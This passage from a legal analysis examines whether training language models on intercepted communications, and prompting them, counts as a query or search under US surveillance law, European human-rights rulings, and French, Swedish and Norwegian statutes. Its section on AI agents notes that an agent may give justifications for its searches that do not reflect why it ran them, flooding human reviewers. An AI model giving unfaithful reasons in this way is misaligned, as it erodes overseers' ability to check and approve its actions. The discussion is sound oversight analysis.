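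Seven months after the purge, in March 2032, the rest of the unreviewed messages from that certification reach their five-year limit. Retraining without them would leave the agency only newer messages and those it had specifically decided to keep. The agency could plan for this by fine-tuning a separate set of added weights on each certification year's messages and discarding the oldest set every March, though the combined model might work less well. A translation model that passes its tests could reasonably stay in use, since a dialect isn't information about anyone. If the agency kept a model that could still answer questions about the supplier and everyone else in those messages, it would keep much of what the limit required it to give up.

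## Is prompting the trained model a new search?

Fine-tuning does not require anyone to read a message or learn anything about the people who wrote it. An analyst who prompts the model and reads its answer can learn about them, so an American has a better chance of challenging the prompt than the training. Under Section 702, the prompt is a query if it uses a term to retrieve raw messages. Under the Fourth Amendment, it is probably a search if the answer exposes something that an American reasonably expects to keep private.

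### Four prompts

The analyst in the worked example asked the model to translate a slang phrase, describe a foreign network and provide information about a named American. Suppose she also pastes in the opening lines of one of the American supplier's emails and tells the model to continue it word for word.

If the model completes the email correctly, down to the phone number in the signature, this last prompt looks much like a query. The opening lines work as a search term, and the analyst reads the raw contents of an intercepted message. Feldman argues that a query presupposes stored information, whereas a prompt only makes a model generate text statistically. That description of the mechanism is accurate, but it is a poor reason for an exemption when the generated text is the email. A compressed file also contains no readable sentences until a computer reconstructs them. According to *Automated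 Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, the FISC's 2023 opinion treated everything from the search term to the retrieved information as a single action, which leaves little reason to care what kind of calculation happens in between.

The Fourth Amendment claim is also strong here because the words are the supplier's own. A court that followed *United States v. Hasbajrami* could treat the prompt as a separate event that the agency must justify. But the analyst learns only the part of the email that she didn't paste in, and she may have needed the part she pasted to extract it.

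The translation prompt is at the other extreme. The analyst takes the phrase from a message she is already reading, and the model explains it from a usage common to thousands of people, so she learns nothing about any of them. But if she asks for an example, the model might give her a sentence it memorized from an American's email. A harmless request would then produce part of a raw message, so an agency can't reliably tell which prompts are safe by looking at the prompts alone.

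The prompt about a named American has the form of a query, since it uses her name as a search term and the analyst plainly wants information about her. The prompt about the network names no American, but the answer may identify one. Either prompt could produce text copied from the emails, a correct conclusion that no email states, or something the model made up.

### Four kinds of output

| Output | Example | Does it retrieve raw messages? | Does it expose an American's private information? |
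|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced text | The supplier's email, word for word | Yes, in substance | Yes, if the email is hers |
| True inference | Her company is close to bankruptcy | Arguable | Often, if it comes from her own emails |
| False statement | She met a bomb maker in Istanbul | Probably not, though the prompt may still be a query | Not by itself |
| General skill | A correct translation | No | No |

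Suppose the analyst asks about the supplier, and the model answers that her company is close to bankruptcy. She never wrote that in any of her fifty emails, but she asked for early payment in one, mentioned a meeting with the bank in another, and offered to sell machinery in a third. FISA defines the contents of a communication to include information about its "substance, purport, or meaning". A summary of her emails would fit that definition, which weakens any government argument that the model retrieved nothing because its sentence appears nowhere in the archive. An inference that goes beyond anything she wrote is harder to classify.

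Suppose a model trained on fifty intercepted emails infers from them that a supplier is in trouble. *Kyllo* makes it harder for the government to argue that, because the answer is an inference, prompting the model isn't a search. The Supreme Court held in that case that surveillance can be a search even if officers must draw inferences from the results. An analyst who had lawfully read the emails could have reached the same conclusion without another search. But if no official has read them, the government first learns of the supplier's troubles from the model's answer.

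The source of the inference is hard to trace. The model could have learned about the company from foreigners' gossip, in which the supplier has no expectation of privacy, or from a local newspaper in its original training data. The answer doesn't show which. Just Security also points out that a model may give a materially different answer when someone repeats the question.

An agency could investigate this with a control that researchers use to study memorization. It would ask each of three models the question 100 times: the original model, the fine-tuned model, and a version fine-tuned without the supplier's fifty emails, which would take about 13 hours to train on one chip. Suppose the original model mentions bankruptcy in 3 answers, the version without her emails in 20, and the fine-tuned model in 85. Her emails then explain most of the result, and she has a good argument that the prompt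 exposed them. If the figures were 3, 82 and 85, the model would have learned it mainly from other people's messages. This test is far too slow for everyday use, but an auditor or a court could order it in a disputed case if the agency still had the training files.

A false statement probably cannot be a search. If the model invents a meeting in Istanbul, the analyst has learned nothing true about the supplier and seen nothing from her papers. The Supreme Court said in *Arizona v. Hicks* that "a search is a search" even if it reveals only the bottom of a turntable, but the officer in that case saw something real that had been out of view. The supplier would have a better argument if the system had opened her emails and misreported them.

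Under the statute, a false answer matters less because an official must justify a query before anyone knows what it will return. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's March 2025 opinion reports that the FBI ran 348 queries solely for evidence of a crime in the fall of 2024. Agents opened message contents from only 62 of them, but the other 286 still counted as queries. Likewise, asking the model about the supplier by name could be a query even if the model makes up the whole answer, at least if it has memorized some raw messages.

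That result makes practical sense because the analyst can't tell that the Istanbul meeting is false without checking, and the obvious way to check is to search the archive for the supplier's emails. That search is a query and needs a specific factual basis. If the model's answer could supply the basis, the agency would gain access to her real correspondence because of an invented meeting. The agency should therefore require some independent evidence before an analyst relies on an unsourced answer to justify a query.

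### Answering from the weights or from the archive

Suppose the agency uses retrieval instead of fine-tuning, so the messages stay in the archive. The analyst asks who supplies the network with parts. The search program finds twenty messages close in meaning to her question, and the model writes an answer that names the supplier.

Retrieval in the engineering sense is very probably retrieval in the statutory sense too. The analyst's question pulled particular raw messages out of storage, and she received their contents, though only in summary. With a log of her question and all twenty messages, an auditor could check whether the question was proper and the answer accurate.

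Feldman accepts that query rules are easier to apply to retrieval than to model weights, but warns that retrieval is slower, depends on a well-maintained database and may produce less fluent answers. Just Security adds that retrieval's effectiveness in intelligence work is unproven.

A fine-tuned model might give the analyst the same sentence about the supplier without retrieving any messages. If lawyers exempted that answer from the query rules for that reason, an agency could avoid the rules by training a model on the archive instead of searching it. The interim guidance prevents this for intercepts under Executive Order 12333. It applies the query rules for those intercepts to prompts of a model fine-tuned on them. Feldman objects that this effectively treats every prompt as a query of the training data. His objection is persuasive for the slang phrase, but much less so for a question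 about the supplier, because there the analyst wants the same information a query would give her.

### An American whom nobody named

Many of the protections for Americans, including the record-keeping duty, depend on what an official types. The Brennan Center's essay in Just Security argues that language models undermine this approach because they match meaning rather than exact words. If someone asks who is organizing a protest, a model can point to a person whose messages never use the word "protest", without anyone entering that person's name or address.

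The same thing happens when the analyst asks about the foreign network and the model names the American supplier. With retrieval, at least, her question is a query and must meet the general standard. But it contains no U.S.-person term, so the additional rules for such terms don't apply. If she worked at the FBI, she wouldn't need the approval required for a U.S.-person query, and the Justice Department wouldn't review her question as one.

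This problem existed before language models. A keyword search for "detonator" could return an American's email, but the analyst had to read the results to notice the American and work out what she was doing. A model can identify her, infer what she was doing, and report the conclusion in a sentence.

Some descriptions count as U.S.-person terms even without a name. Agencies' querying procedures define these as terms reasonably likely to identify a specific American, alone or combined with other information. "The Ohio company that ships valves to the network" would probably qualify, but "Who supplies the network?" would not, because the analyst may not know that an American is involved.

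The analyst's next prompt might be "What else has she been doing?" This singles out one American, but the only word in the log that refers to her is "she". If the secret FISC ruling of March 2026 held what news outlets reported about filter tools, its reasoning should also cover a follow-up question in a conversation. The agency would then have to record both the prompt and the person the analyst meant.

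### Queries written by AI agents

An AI agent is a model that can plan a task and use tools, such as a search program, without a person directing each step. Suppose the analyst tells an agent to map the network, and it runs forty searches of the archive. The fifth turns up the supplier's email address, which the agent uses as the term for the twelfth. The agent has therefore entered a U.S.-person term, even though the analyst never did. The NSA's automated searches for known identifiers already count as queries, so the twelfth search very probably does too.

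Having nobody read the intermediate results may not help the agency. According to *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, the FISC reasoned in 2023 that inspecting or analyzing retrieved messages raises privacy concerns whether a person or an algorithm does it. An agent that reads the supplier's emails to decide what to search for next is analyzing them. The statute may be stricter here than the human-exposure theory, under which the twelfth search wouldn't matter until something from it reached the analyst.

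Every query also needs a justification beforehand. The Texas note argues that current AI systems probably can't provide one without first accessing the protected database, and concludes that human analysts must stay in charge of searching. This seems too strict for the twelfth search. A human analyst who found the supplier's address in an email from a lawful search about the network could cite that email as her reason for the next search, and an agent can cite it too. The analyst can justify the first search herself when she assigns the task.

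A more serious problem is that an agent's explanations may be unreliable. A model could write thousands of plausible justifications in an afternoon, and the reasons it gives may not be what led it to run the search. A Just Security article raises the concern that large numbers of machine-written reasons for keeping messages longer would weaken the requirement that an official sign off on them. Approval of queries could weaken in the same way if a supervisor has to review hundreds at a time.

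One solution is to have the agent stop before using a term that identifies an American and wait for the analyst's approval. If only two of the forty searches involve such a term, it would stop twice. The FBI's rule for batch queries is only a partial precedent, because the lawyer who approves a batch can see all of it in advance, whereas an agent chooses later terms based on what it finds. An agency would have to approve those later terms one by one or set limits at the start.

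### Would the rules make the model unusable?

The practical objection to treating every prompt as a query is the number of prompts. If 5,000 analysts each enter 40 a day, the agency has to handle 200,000, many of them requests to translate a phrase or shorten a paragraph. Requiring a specific factual basis for each would take up much of the analysts' time and protect hardly anyone.

Existing rules may already discourage some useful searches. FBI queries about Americans fell from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,400 in 2025, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's summary of a report by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog. The board inferred that recent reforms were deterring unnecessary queries, but worried that agents had also become reluctant to run proper ones.

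Review would be another bottleneck. The Justice Department must audit each of the FBI's U.S.-person queries. By mid-March 2025, it had reported to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court on about 4,700 queries from the previous eleven months, of which 31 had broken the querying standard. The agency in this example, at 200,000 prompts a day, would enter about 4,700 in roughly half an hour.

These figures are a reason not to apply a rule to every prompt, but narrower rules are possible. One could apply only to certain outputs, in line with Feldman's view that compliance should depend on what the user sees. Software would check each answer and withhold any information about an American until the analyst wrote down why she needed it. If 1 percent of answers contained such information, analysts would write 2,000 justifications a day, or two per analyst in a five-day week.

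The FBI once had a similar rule. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the FBI's earlier procedures required a written justification only when an agent wanted to view a query's results, while the 2024 procedures required one before the query. An output rule would return to the weaker arrangement, where an official can ask about anyone and has to give a reason only if something turns up. It would also depend on software recognizing when an answer describes an American without naming them.

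A rule could also depend on the prompt's purpose. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center told The American Prospect that Congress should redefine "query" to cover any search meant to access or locate information about Americans, "no matter where it lives or how it's retrieved". This would cover the prompt about a named American, whether the answer came from the weights or the archive and whether it was true or false, but not the translation prompt. The U.S. Intelligence Community's interim guidance offers slight support for this approach by telling agencies to consider what documentation, if any, is appropriate for prompts "designed to return U.S. person information".

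A purpose rule would not cover the supplier if she turned up unexpectedly in an answer about the network, but an output rule could. An agency could therefore require a reason before an analyst seeks information about an American, and another before the system shows information about an American the analyst wasn't looking for. Most of the 200,000 prompts would not need either reason.

The same choice affects the proposed warrant requirement. If a warrant were required only when an official entered a U.S.-person term, an analyst could ask about the network and read what the supplier had been doing without a judge's approval.

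## How do European courts treat what follows interception?

U.S. courts must find a search or seizure before the Fourth Amendment limits what an agency does with its archive. European courts first ask the broader question of whether the state has interfered with someone's private life. They usually find that it has, so most of the argument is about whether the interference was justified. Storing a message and analyzing it can each need a justification, so an agency that trains a model can't end a European case by showing that nobody read the messages.

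### Interference and justification

The main text is Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects everyone's private and family life, home and correspondence. The convention binds 46 countries, including the United Kingdom. *Mass surveillance* (2024), a factsheet by the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg on its own case law, describes how the court applies Article 8. Once the court finds an interference, it asks whether the state acted in accordance with the law, pursued a legitimate aim such as national security, and acted proportionately to that aim.

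In *Leander v. Sweden* (1987), the court held that merely storing information about someone's private life is enough to establish an interference. It later added that this holds even if the information is in a code that only a computer can read and few people can interpret. One of the cases behind that rule, *S. and Marper v. United Kingdom* (2008), concerned DNA profiles of people who had not been convicted, and the United Kingdom lost because it could not justify keeping them. In *Boroian*, the American case about a convicted man's profile, the judges asked only whether matching it again was a new search.

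### The stages of bulk interception

On May 25, 2021, the 17-judge Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights decided two cases on bulk interception. *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* concerned British programs revealed by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. In *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden*, a public-interest law foundation challenged the rules for the FRA, Sweden's interception agency.

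The Swedish government argued that there was no interference before an analyst examined a message, and that an analyst was very unlikely to examine the foundation's. This is close to the human-exposure theory, and the court rejected it. It described bulk interception as a gradual process with four stages:

1. The agency intercepts communications and initially keeps them.
2. Computers apply search terms, called selectors, to what the agency has kept.
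3. Analysts examine the selected communications.
4. The agency keeps the data and uses the "final product", for instance by sharing it.

Article 8 applies at every stage, and the interference grows as the process advances. Intercepting messages and immediately discarding some of them is not a particularly significant interference. The need for safeguards is greatest when someone analyzes information about a particular person or an analyst reads the contents of messages.

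The court therefore requires "end-to-end safeguards". The state must assess at each stage whether its measures are necessary and proportionate. A body independent of the executive must authorize the operation at the outset, and independent bodies must supervise it and later review it. The agency must keep detailed records throughout and justify each selector that identifies a particular person. National law must clearly define eight matters, including the procedures for "selecting, examining and using" intercepts, the precautions for sharing them, and the circumstances in which the agency must destroy them.

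Britain and Sweden both lost, though the court did not forbid bulk interception. In the British system, a government minister authorized the interception, warrant applications left out the categories of search terms, and search terms linked to an individual did not need prior approval. Sweden's system met most of the requirements but failed because it had no clear rule for destroying material without personal data, no duty to consider privacy before sharing intelligence abroad, and no effective review afterward.

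Commentators disagree about how much the later stages count. According to the Information Law and Policy Centre's *Not So Grand* (2021), the British judgment means that accessing data is no longer "a separate and further interference". On that reading, training would deepen one continuing interference instead of starting another. Whether training is a separate interference matters less in Strasbourg than in an American court, since the state has to assess each stage anyway, but it affects how strictly judges review a single step. The court makes a "global assessment" of the system, much as the FISC does, and strong safeguards in one place can make up for weak ones elsewhere. Sweden's law, for example, did not require the FRA to log its searches. The court called this a shortcoming but tolerated it because internal instructions required logs and outside bodies oversaw the agency.

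In *National Security as Exception*, Duroy and Scheinin (2026) make the more fundamental criticism that the court has stopped testing whether mass surveillance is proportionate and has given governments a procedural checklist instead, which turns national security into an exception to the right to privacy. The two judgments partly support this. The court let each state decide whether to have bulk interception and focused mostly on the rules for running it. If it treated training the same way, it would ask who approved the training, who checked it and what records exist, and would be unlikely to prohibit it outright.

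### Interception for "development activities"

The Swedish case is also the closest the court has come to addressing the building of AI systems. Swedish law allows interception for eight intelligence purposes, such as following foreign military threats. Separately, it lets the FRA intercept signals to follow technical change and to develop the technology that signals intelligence needs. FRA staff may read and store signals obtained for these "development activities" even if the signals are unrelated to the eight purposes.

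The foundation objected that this gave the agency too much discretion. The government answered that the FRA had to keep adapting its tools, and that it was interested in the flow of traffic and the systems carrying it. The court found this convincing. It described the interference as one of "very low intensity" because the data was "not in a form destined to generate intelligence". It also relied on three safeguards. The FRA needed a permit from a special court for this work, an independent inspectorate supervised it, and nobody could use the results as intelligence unless they fell within the eight purposes and the agency's assigned tasks.

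An agency could cite this passage to defend a translation model, since the engineers don't care what any particular person said. The comparison is imperfect because the FRA was studying the routes messages take, while a language model learns from their words. The court's reason for calling the interference slight doesn't apply to a model that answers questions about people, because the agency builds that model to generate intelligence. The Swedish case also concerned new interception for development, not the reuse of old intercepts. Reuse brings in no additional messages, but the agency collected the reused messages for their contents.

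### Strasbourg rulings since 2021

No later Strasbourg judgment appears to deal with training, but several affect who could complain about it and what a state may do. In *Ekimdzhiev and Others v. Bulgaria* (2022), the court found separate violations in Bulgaria's rules on secret surveillance and on keeping and accessing communications data. The written rules were inadequate, especially as officials applied them, so an agency could not rely on a well-drafted training policy that its engineers ignored.

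In *Wieder and Guarnieri v. United Kingdom* (2023), the British tribunal for surveillance complaints had refused to investigate two men's complaints because they lived outside the United Kingdom, Scottish Legal News' *ECtHR* reported. The European Court of Human Rights held that the interference with their privacy fell within British jurisdiction and violated Article 8. If the agency in the worked example were British, the foreigners who wrote the other 9.8 million messages could therefore have claims too, though they probably could not in the United States.

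In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the court ruled against a Russian law that made messaging services store users' communications and help the security services decrypt them. Duroy and Scheinin welcome the judgment because it recognizes an essential core of privacy that a state may not invade even for national security. They warn that it could remain an isolated ruling against Russia unless the court applies the same principle to a western European country. It is unclear whether training would invade that core. Training a translation model that can't reproduce anyone's messages almost certainly would not, but training a model that can describe the private life of everyone in an archive might.

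### Germany's Constitutional Court

German judges have gone further in treating automated analysis as an interference in its own right. In December 2018, the Federal Constitutional Court ruled on police cameras in Bavaria that read passing cars' number plates and compared them with lists of wanted vehicles. It held that the check interfered with every driver's rights, even when the plate matched nothing and the system deleted the data at once. In the worked example, Kerr's approach would disregard the roughly 198,000 Americans' messages that a threat classifier scanned but didn't flag. The German approach would treat those scans as interferences too, though it considers a check less serious if it takes seconds and has no consequences.

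In May 2020, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the constitution's protection of private telecommunications also covers foreigners abroad. The law therefore had to set proper limits on how the foreign intelligence service intercepted, used and shared foreigners' messages.

The ruling that bears most directly on training came on February 16, 2023, in the Federal Constitutional Court's *Automated data analysis* (2023). The state of Hesse had bought software from the American company Palantir to link police databases that officers had previously searched separately. About 2,100 people had access, and the police used it in some 14,000 cases a year. Hamburg had passed a similar law but had not used it. The court held that automated analysis interferes with the rights of anyone whose personal data goes into it, for two reasons:

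- The police use data beyond the grounds that originally justified collecting it.
- The software can produce new knowledge about people, such as a profile of their movements or relationships, that officers could not have assembled by hand.

For the first kind of interference, the court asks whether the purpose has changed. An authority may generally reuse its data for the same task and to protect the same interests, without showing a new danger or suspicion. Under a test called hypothetical recollection, it may use the data for a new purpose only if the constitution would allow it to collect the data again, by equally intrusive means, for that purpose. The data must also provide a specific basis for further investigation. Passing data to another authority counts as a change of purpose.

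The second kind of interference needs additional justification, which depends on what data the software may use and what it may do with that data. The court considers an analysis more serious if it looks for statistical patterns without starting from a search term. The lack of a search term would therefore count against a German agency, although it helps an American agency argue that training is not a query.

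The court also warned that self-learning systems, meaning AI, can develop their own profiles of suspects, and that their results become harder to check as the systems move away from what people programmed. The police may use them only with special procedural safeguards. The court did not say what those safeguards must be, or decide whether the two laws sufficiently limited the reuse of intercepted communications, because the complainants had not properly raised either point.

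Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down the Hamburg provision that allowed analysis as a precaution against future crimes. It let Hesse keep its version until September 2023 under strict conditions, one of which excluded data from telecommunications surveillance. The GFF, the civil liberties group behind the case, says that two more complaints are pending, against laws in Bavaria and Hesse. The court could use either case to specify the missing safeguards.

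### The EU Court of Justice and national security

The Court of Justice of the European Union, in Luxembourg, applies EU law and is separate from the Strasbourg court. In *La Quadrature du Net* (October 2020), it considered a French law that let intelligence agencies make telecommunications companies screen their customers' traffic and location data for signs of terrorism. The court held that the screening interfered with the rights of everyone whose data the companies analyzed, whether or not it led officials to identify anyone. It allowed such screening only for a limited time, and only when a country faces a serious threat to national security that is real and either present or foreseeable. A court or independent body must be able to review the screening, and a person must recheck every match.

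*Ligue des droits humains* (2022) concerned passenger name records, the booking data that airlines send to governments. In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that governments' powers over this data must be limited to what is strictly necessary. The EU directive on these records lets governments compare passengers with "pre-determined criteria". According to *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, the court held that this wording rules out machine learning systems that can change how they assess passengers "without human intervention or review".

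That ruling does not ban all AI. A model frozen after training does not change during use, and officials could review it before each update. But the court was also concerned that nobody could explain why such a system had singled out a passenger, and freezing a model's weights does not make them easier to interpret.

Neither judgment may apply to an intelligence agency's own training run, because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. The Luxembourg court held in *La Quadrature du Net* that EU law applies when a state makes a communications company keep, analyze or hand over data, even for national security. When an agency intercepts messages itself without requiring a company to do anything, EU privacy rules for communications don't apply, and only national law and the European Convention limit the interception. Duroy and Scheinin add that the court has begun to accept,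 for national security, practices it once considered inherently impermissible.

If a European agency compelled companies to supply the 10 million messages, EU law would govern the disclosure. It probably would not govern the agency's use of its own computers to fine-tune a model years later, although critics could argue that a law compelling disclosure must also limit what happens to the data. EU law would apply more clearly if the state made a phone company train the model.

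### Would training be a further interference?

The German court would be the most likely to treat training on intercepted communications as a search or seizure. Its 2023 ruling covers any use of stored data beyond the grounds for collecting it, whether or not fine-tuning reveals anything. An agency could reply that training is not "analysis" because it produces no findings about anyone, but that would not address the court's other reason, that the data is being used beyond the grounds for collecting it.

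The harder issue is whether training changes the purpose. A foreign intelligence service that trains a translation model for its own analysts can argue that the task and the protected interests are the same. If the judges found that the purpose had changed, the service would probably lose. It is hard to imagine a court allowing it to intercept millions of private calls again just to teach a model slang, and a call about waiting outside a school is no basis for an investigation. Giving the finished model to the police would be a change of purpose if the model still contained personal data, and arguably even if it only revealed such data in its answers.

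The Strasbourg court would probably also find that Article 8 applies to training, which is a form of automated processing and use. Fine-tuning doesn't exactly match the court's four stages, since it uses messages that no selector has picked out and no analyst has examined, but the court said the stages need not be distinct or follow in strict order. Whether it called training a further interference or part of a continuing one, it would expect the state to have assessed whether the training was necessary and proportionate.

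The rule about coded material helps people whose messages a model has memorized. If the weights contain the supplier's signature, it should not matter to the Strasbourg court that they look like meaningless numbers, and the agency would need to justify storing the signature. The court also said that states must at least require agencies to delete intercepts that are no longer relevant to signals intelligence. It has not decided whether that duty extends to a model trained on them. If the model learned only a dialect, the interference may have ended when training ended.

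European courts have also not settled whether a general legal power to "process" or "use" intercepts is clear enough to cover training, or whether an independent body must approve each training run. The Swedish foundation complained that the court issuing the FRA's permits did not have to consider how the agency would later use the data, for instance to compile profiles of individuals. The Strasbourg judges nevertheless accepted the permit system, partly because other bodies supervised what the agency did afterward. A state might therefore not need separate approval for training if an inspector with full access can examine the training files and stop the work.

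People would at least have a realistic chance of bringing these questions to court. The Strasbourg court said in *Wieder and Guarnieri* that the standard for showing oneself to be a victim of bulk interception "cannot be unreasonably high", as quoted in Privacy International's *Judgment says that UK cannot digitally spy on people outside its borders*. Someone in the supplier's position might be able to challenge the rules on training without proving that her emails were in the training data.

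## Which countries' laws allow intercepts to be used for training systems?

European judges expect each use of intercepts to have a clear basis in national law, so an agency that wants to train a model on them has to find that basis in its own country's statute. French, Swedish, Norwegian and British statutes partly provide it by allowing intelligence agencies to use real communications to develop or test technical systems. None of the four mentions language models, and they differ on whether engineers may reuse an archive like the one in the worked example or may only intercept new material for the purpose.

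### France: keeping old intercepts for research

French law comes closest to allowing training on an existing archive. The record of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, shows that the lawmaker who presented a 2021 bill on terrorism and intelligence in committee proposed keeping a Senate change to article 8. The change opened up research and development on data from "intelligence techniques", the French legal term for surveillance methods such as interception. The bill became law on July 30 as *LOI no 2021-998 du 30 juillet 2021* (Journal officiel, 2021).

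The provision is now in article L. 822-2 of the Internal Security Code, which limits how long agencies may keep what they collect. The normal limit for correspondence intercepted in France is thirty days. As amended in 2021, the article lets agencies keep material for up to five years after collection if they need it to develop technical means of collecting and exploiting intelligence. They may not use it to monitor the people concerned, and they must store it so that nobody can search for those people's identities. Before each research program begins, the Prime Minister must get an opinion from the CNCTR, the independent commission that oversees surveillance in France, and approve the program's technical parameters. The commission then checks that the agencies follow these conditions.

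These rules suit the dialect problem well. A French agency that intercepted a call about waiting outside a school would normally have to delete it within a month, but could keep it for about five years if it needed the call to build a transcription tool. Because the approval applies to the research program, French law treats development as a separate use that needs its own justification, even if the interception was lawful.

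The ban on monitoring limits what an agency can build. A translation model can translate new intercepts without revealing anything about the people whose old messages trained it. But an agency that used a model to answer questions about the American supplier from her stored emails would be indirectly monitoring her. The government could argue that the ban covers analysts who consult the stored emails but not a finished model. That argument is weak if the model has memorized the emails, because an analyst could then retrieve them by typing her name.

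An agency with approval for a research program would presumably need separate authority to run the finished tool on live traffic. The Conseil d'État, which advises the government on bills, noted in its opinion that the 2021 legislation also changed the rules on "the algorithm", a technique for automatically screening connection data.

### Sweden: intercepting in order to develop

The FRA may still intercept signals for the development purpose that the Strasbourg court accepted. *SFS 2009:967* (Svensk författningssamling, 2009) already included that purpose, on condition that the interception was necessary for defense intelligence. *Lag om ändring i lagen (2008:717) om signalspaning i försvarsunderrättelseverksamhet* (Svensk författningssamling, 2026), an amending act in force since August 1, 2026, keeps it. A second amending act, published in Svensk författningssamling, the official statute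 book, on August 25, also keeps it and renames defense intelligence "foreign intelligence" from January 1, 2027.

Before the FRA intercepts anything for development, it needs direction from the government and then a permit from a special intelligence court. Several agencies, including the Security Service, may direct its ordinary intelligence work, but only the government may direct its development work. The permit application must describe the assignment and the need for it, the cables the FRA wants access to, and the search terms or categories of terms it will use. A permit lasts at most six months, and the court can renew it for six months at a time.

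The court may grant a permit only if no less intrusive method would work and the assignment is expected to yield information whose value clearly outweighs the intrusion on privacy. This test is hard to apply to training, because training produces a tool rather than information about anyone. A judge could count the value of what the tool later helps analysts understand. Otherwise the test would block much of the development that the statute permits. But the value of a future tool is easy to overstate, and an engineer can always argue that more data would improve the model.

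All these controls apply to interception. The signals act does not expressly require the FRA to seek another permit before copying messages it already holds into a training set, so the act gives no clear answer for the agency in the worked example. The rule on destruction offers some guidance. The FRA must immediately destroy a recording once it judges the contents unimportant for the activities in section 1 or section 1a, and section 1 includes development as well as intelligence. On a literal reading, the FRA could therefore keep a call with no intelligence value because it is a good sample of a dialect.

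Critics could answer that the legislature can't have meant to exempt a message from destruction merely because it contains ordinary speech, since every message does. That is a strong objection to keeping a whole archive, but a weaker one to keeping a limited sample, especially because section 1a covers military-style preparedness exercises, which also aren't intelligence work. The legislature evidently accepted that a recording can matter for reasons other than intelligence.

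The new section 1a lets the FRA intercept signals during exercises to prepare for a national emergency, but nothing it collects that way may result in intelligence reports. The act contains no equally strict ban for signals intercepted for development. The FRA could hardly develop useful technology if analysts could never benefit from it, but without such a ban, a model that has memorized messages could reveal their contents in answers that end up in a report. The Strasbourg judges relied on a looser limit, that intercepts be used only for a listed intelligence purpose, and the list has since grown from eight purposes to nine.

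The act sets no fixed storage period for development data, although a separate statute governs personal data at the FRA. The Swedish government proposed changes to that statute in the bill behind the June act. The bill also described the agency's development activities separately from its intelligence work. Under the act, a person can ask a panel within the oversight authority to check whether the FRA has intercepted their messages and handled them lawfully. The panel, chaired by judges or people with similar legal experience, must give reasons for its answer and can order the FRA to destroy recordings if the interception went beyond a permit. The act refers to recordings and transcripts, so the panel would have to interpret those words broadly to order the destruction of a model.

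### Norway: thirty seconds an hour

Norwegian legislators wrote the most detailed rules. Under Stortinget's *Lovvedtak 134 (2019–2020)* (2020), the intelligence act as parliament adopted it, the Norwegian Intelligence Service can have telecommunications companies copy traffic that crosses the border. Before it can search that traffic usefully, it has to know what is in the cables. Section 7-5 therefore lets it take unfiltered extracts for testing. An extract may last no more than 30 seconds, and the service may take only one an hour:

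longest total per day = 24 × 30 seconds = 12 minutes

The service must keep the extracts apart from its other data and delete them within 14 days, so it can hold at most 168 minutes of traffic at a time. Only technical specialists who do no intelligence analysis may work on them, and two must be present whenever anyone sets up or analyzes an extract.

The limit is less strict than it sounds because it restricts the length of an extract but not the amount of data in it. If a cable carried 100 gigabits a second, one 30-second extract would contain 375 gigabytes, in the same range as all the text reported for the Unit 8200 model. Most of the data would probably be video or encrypted, and the conversations would be fragments. An engineer could learn a great deal about data formats from the extract, but it would be much less useful for teaching a model how people talk.

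The act also allows the service to use the extracts only to make selection, filtering, storage and search possible, to understand the signals and recognize formats, and for "other technical support". A model that sorts traffic by format or filters out domestic messages easily fits these purposes. A translation model might count as technical support, though the examples concern handling traffic more than understanding what people say. A model that describes a foreign network and its suppliers does not fit any of the permitted purposes.

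One sentence in section 7-5 comes closer to a rule for models than anything in the other three statutes. The service may keep technical parameters and processed analyses of test data for as long as the permitted purposes require, provided that nobody can link them to individuals. Parliament wrote the sentence with network measurements in mind, but a model's weights are parameters in the engineering sense, and one could also describe them as a processed analysis of the data. On that reading, the service may keep a model that has learned only formats or vocabulary after the extracts are gone. It would have 14 days to delete a model that can recite somebody's phone number, the same limit that applies to the extracts. The test of whether material can be linked to individuals is much the same as the distinction between learning a skill and storing a message.

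#### Why the service wanted real traffic

Forsvarsdepartementet's *Delt ikraftsetting av lov 19. juni 2020 nr. 77 om Etterretningstjenesten* (2022), which let testing begin before the system went into operation, explains the need for real data. The defense ministry argued that only real traffic showed the structure and volume of the data streams, and that engineers needed it to make sure the system could remove traffic irrelevant to intelligence. The second reason is a serious argument for some training on intercepts, because software meant to recognize and remove Americans' messages, for example, may work badly if its developers have never tried it on any.

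An instruction attached to the decision barred the service from using the test data to produce or analyze intelligence, either during testing or afterward. The service could pass the data on only as anonymous totals. Under such an instruction, the agency in the worked example could test a filter on the 10 million messages, but it could not give analysts a model that used those messages to answer questions.

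Testing needed less outside approval than intelligence. The head of the service made the decision after giving the telecommunications company a chance to comment, and had to inform the oversight committee and the communications regulator. By then Regjeringen, the Norwegian government, had proposed that the Oslo District Court should decide on copying traffic for intelligence, but that the head of the service should still decide when the copies were only for testing and analysis. Parliament adopted court control over copying traffic in June 2023, in Stortinget's *Lovvedtak 95 (2022–2023)* (2023). Lighter approval for testing makes sense if the data can't produce intelligence, but that reason no longer holds if analysts can get the contents through a model.

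#### Other archives

Section 7-5 governs only test extracts from the border cables. The service also collects raw data in bulk by other means, such as interception abroad, and may keep it for 15 years, a period the head of the service can extend by up to five years at a time. The act lets the service process personal data when "intelligence purposes" require it, so whether engineers may train on this material depends on what that phrase means.

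The act defines intelligence purposes as the service's tasks under chapter 3. Most of these tasks concern foreign threats, but section 3-5 adds gathering and analyzing the information the service needs to be able to collect intelligence. Its listed aims include maintaining and developing the service's technology and methods. The service could therefore argue that training a translation model is itself an intelligence purpose. Critics could reply that section 3-5 covers only information about the conditions for interception, such as how a network works, and not a private conversation about picking up a child.

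The disagreement matters because, if training is not an intelligence purpose, the act makes the service subject to Norway's general data protection law, with some exceptions, and the service would need a legal basis for using the messages. The 2022 instruction gives the service some support, since it prohibited using test data for the tasks in sections 3-1 to 3-4 but did not mention section 3-5. The ministry apparently regarded developing capabilities as different from producing intelligence.

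Section 4-6 is stricter about people in Norway, whom the service normally may not target. The service can collect information about them when strictly necessary to test equipment or train staff, but it must use the information for nothing else, keep it apart from other data, and delete it by the end of the test unless the person agrees otherwise. That deadline would be hard to meet if a model had memorized the information.

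#### What the overseers found

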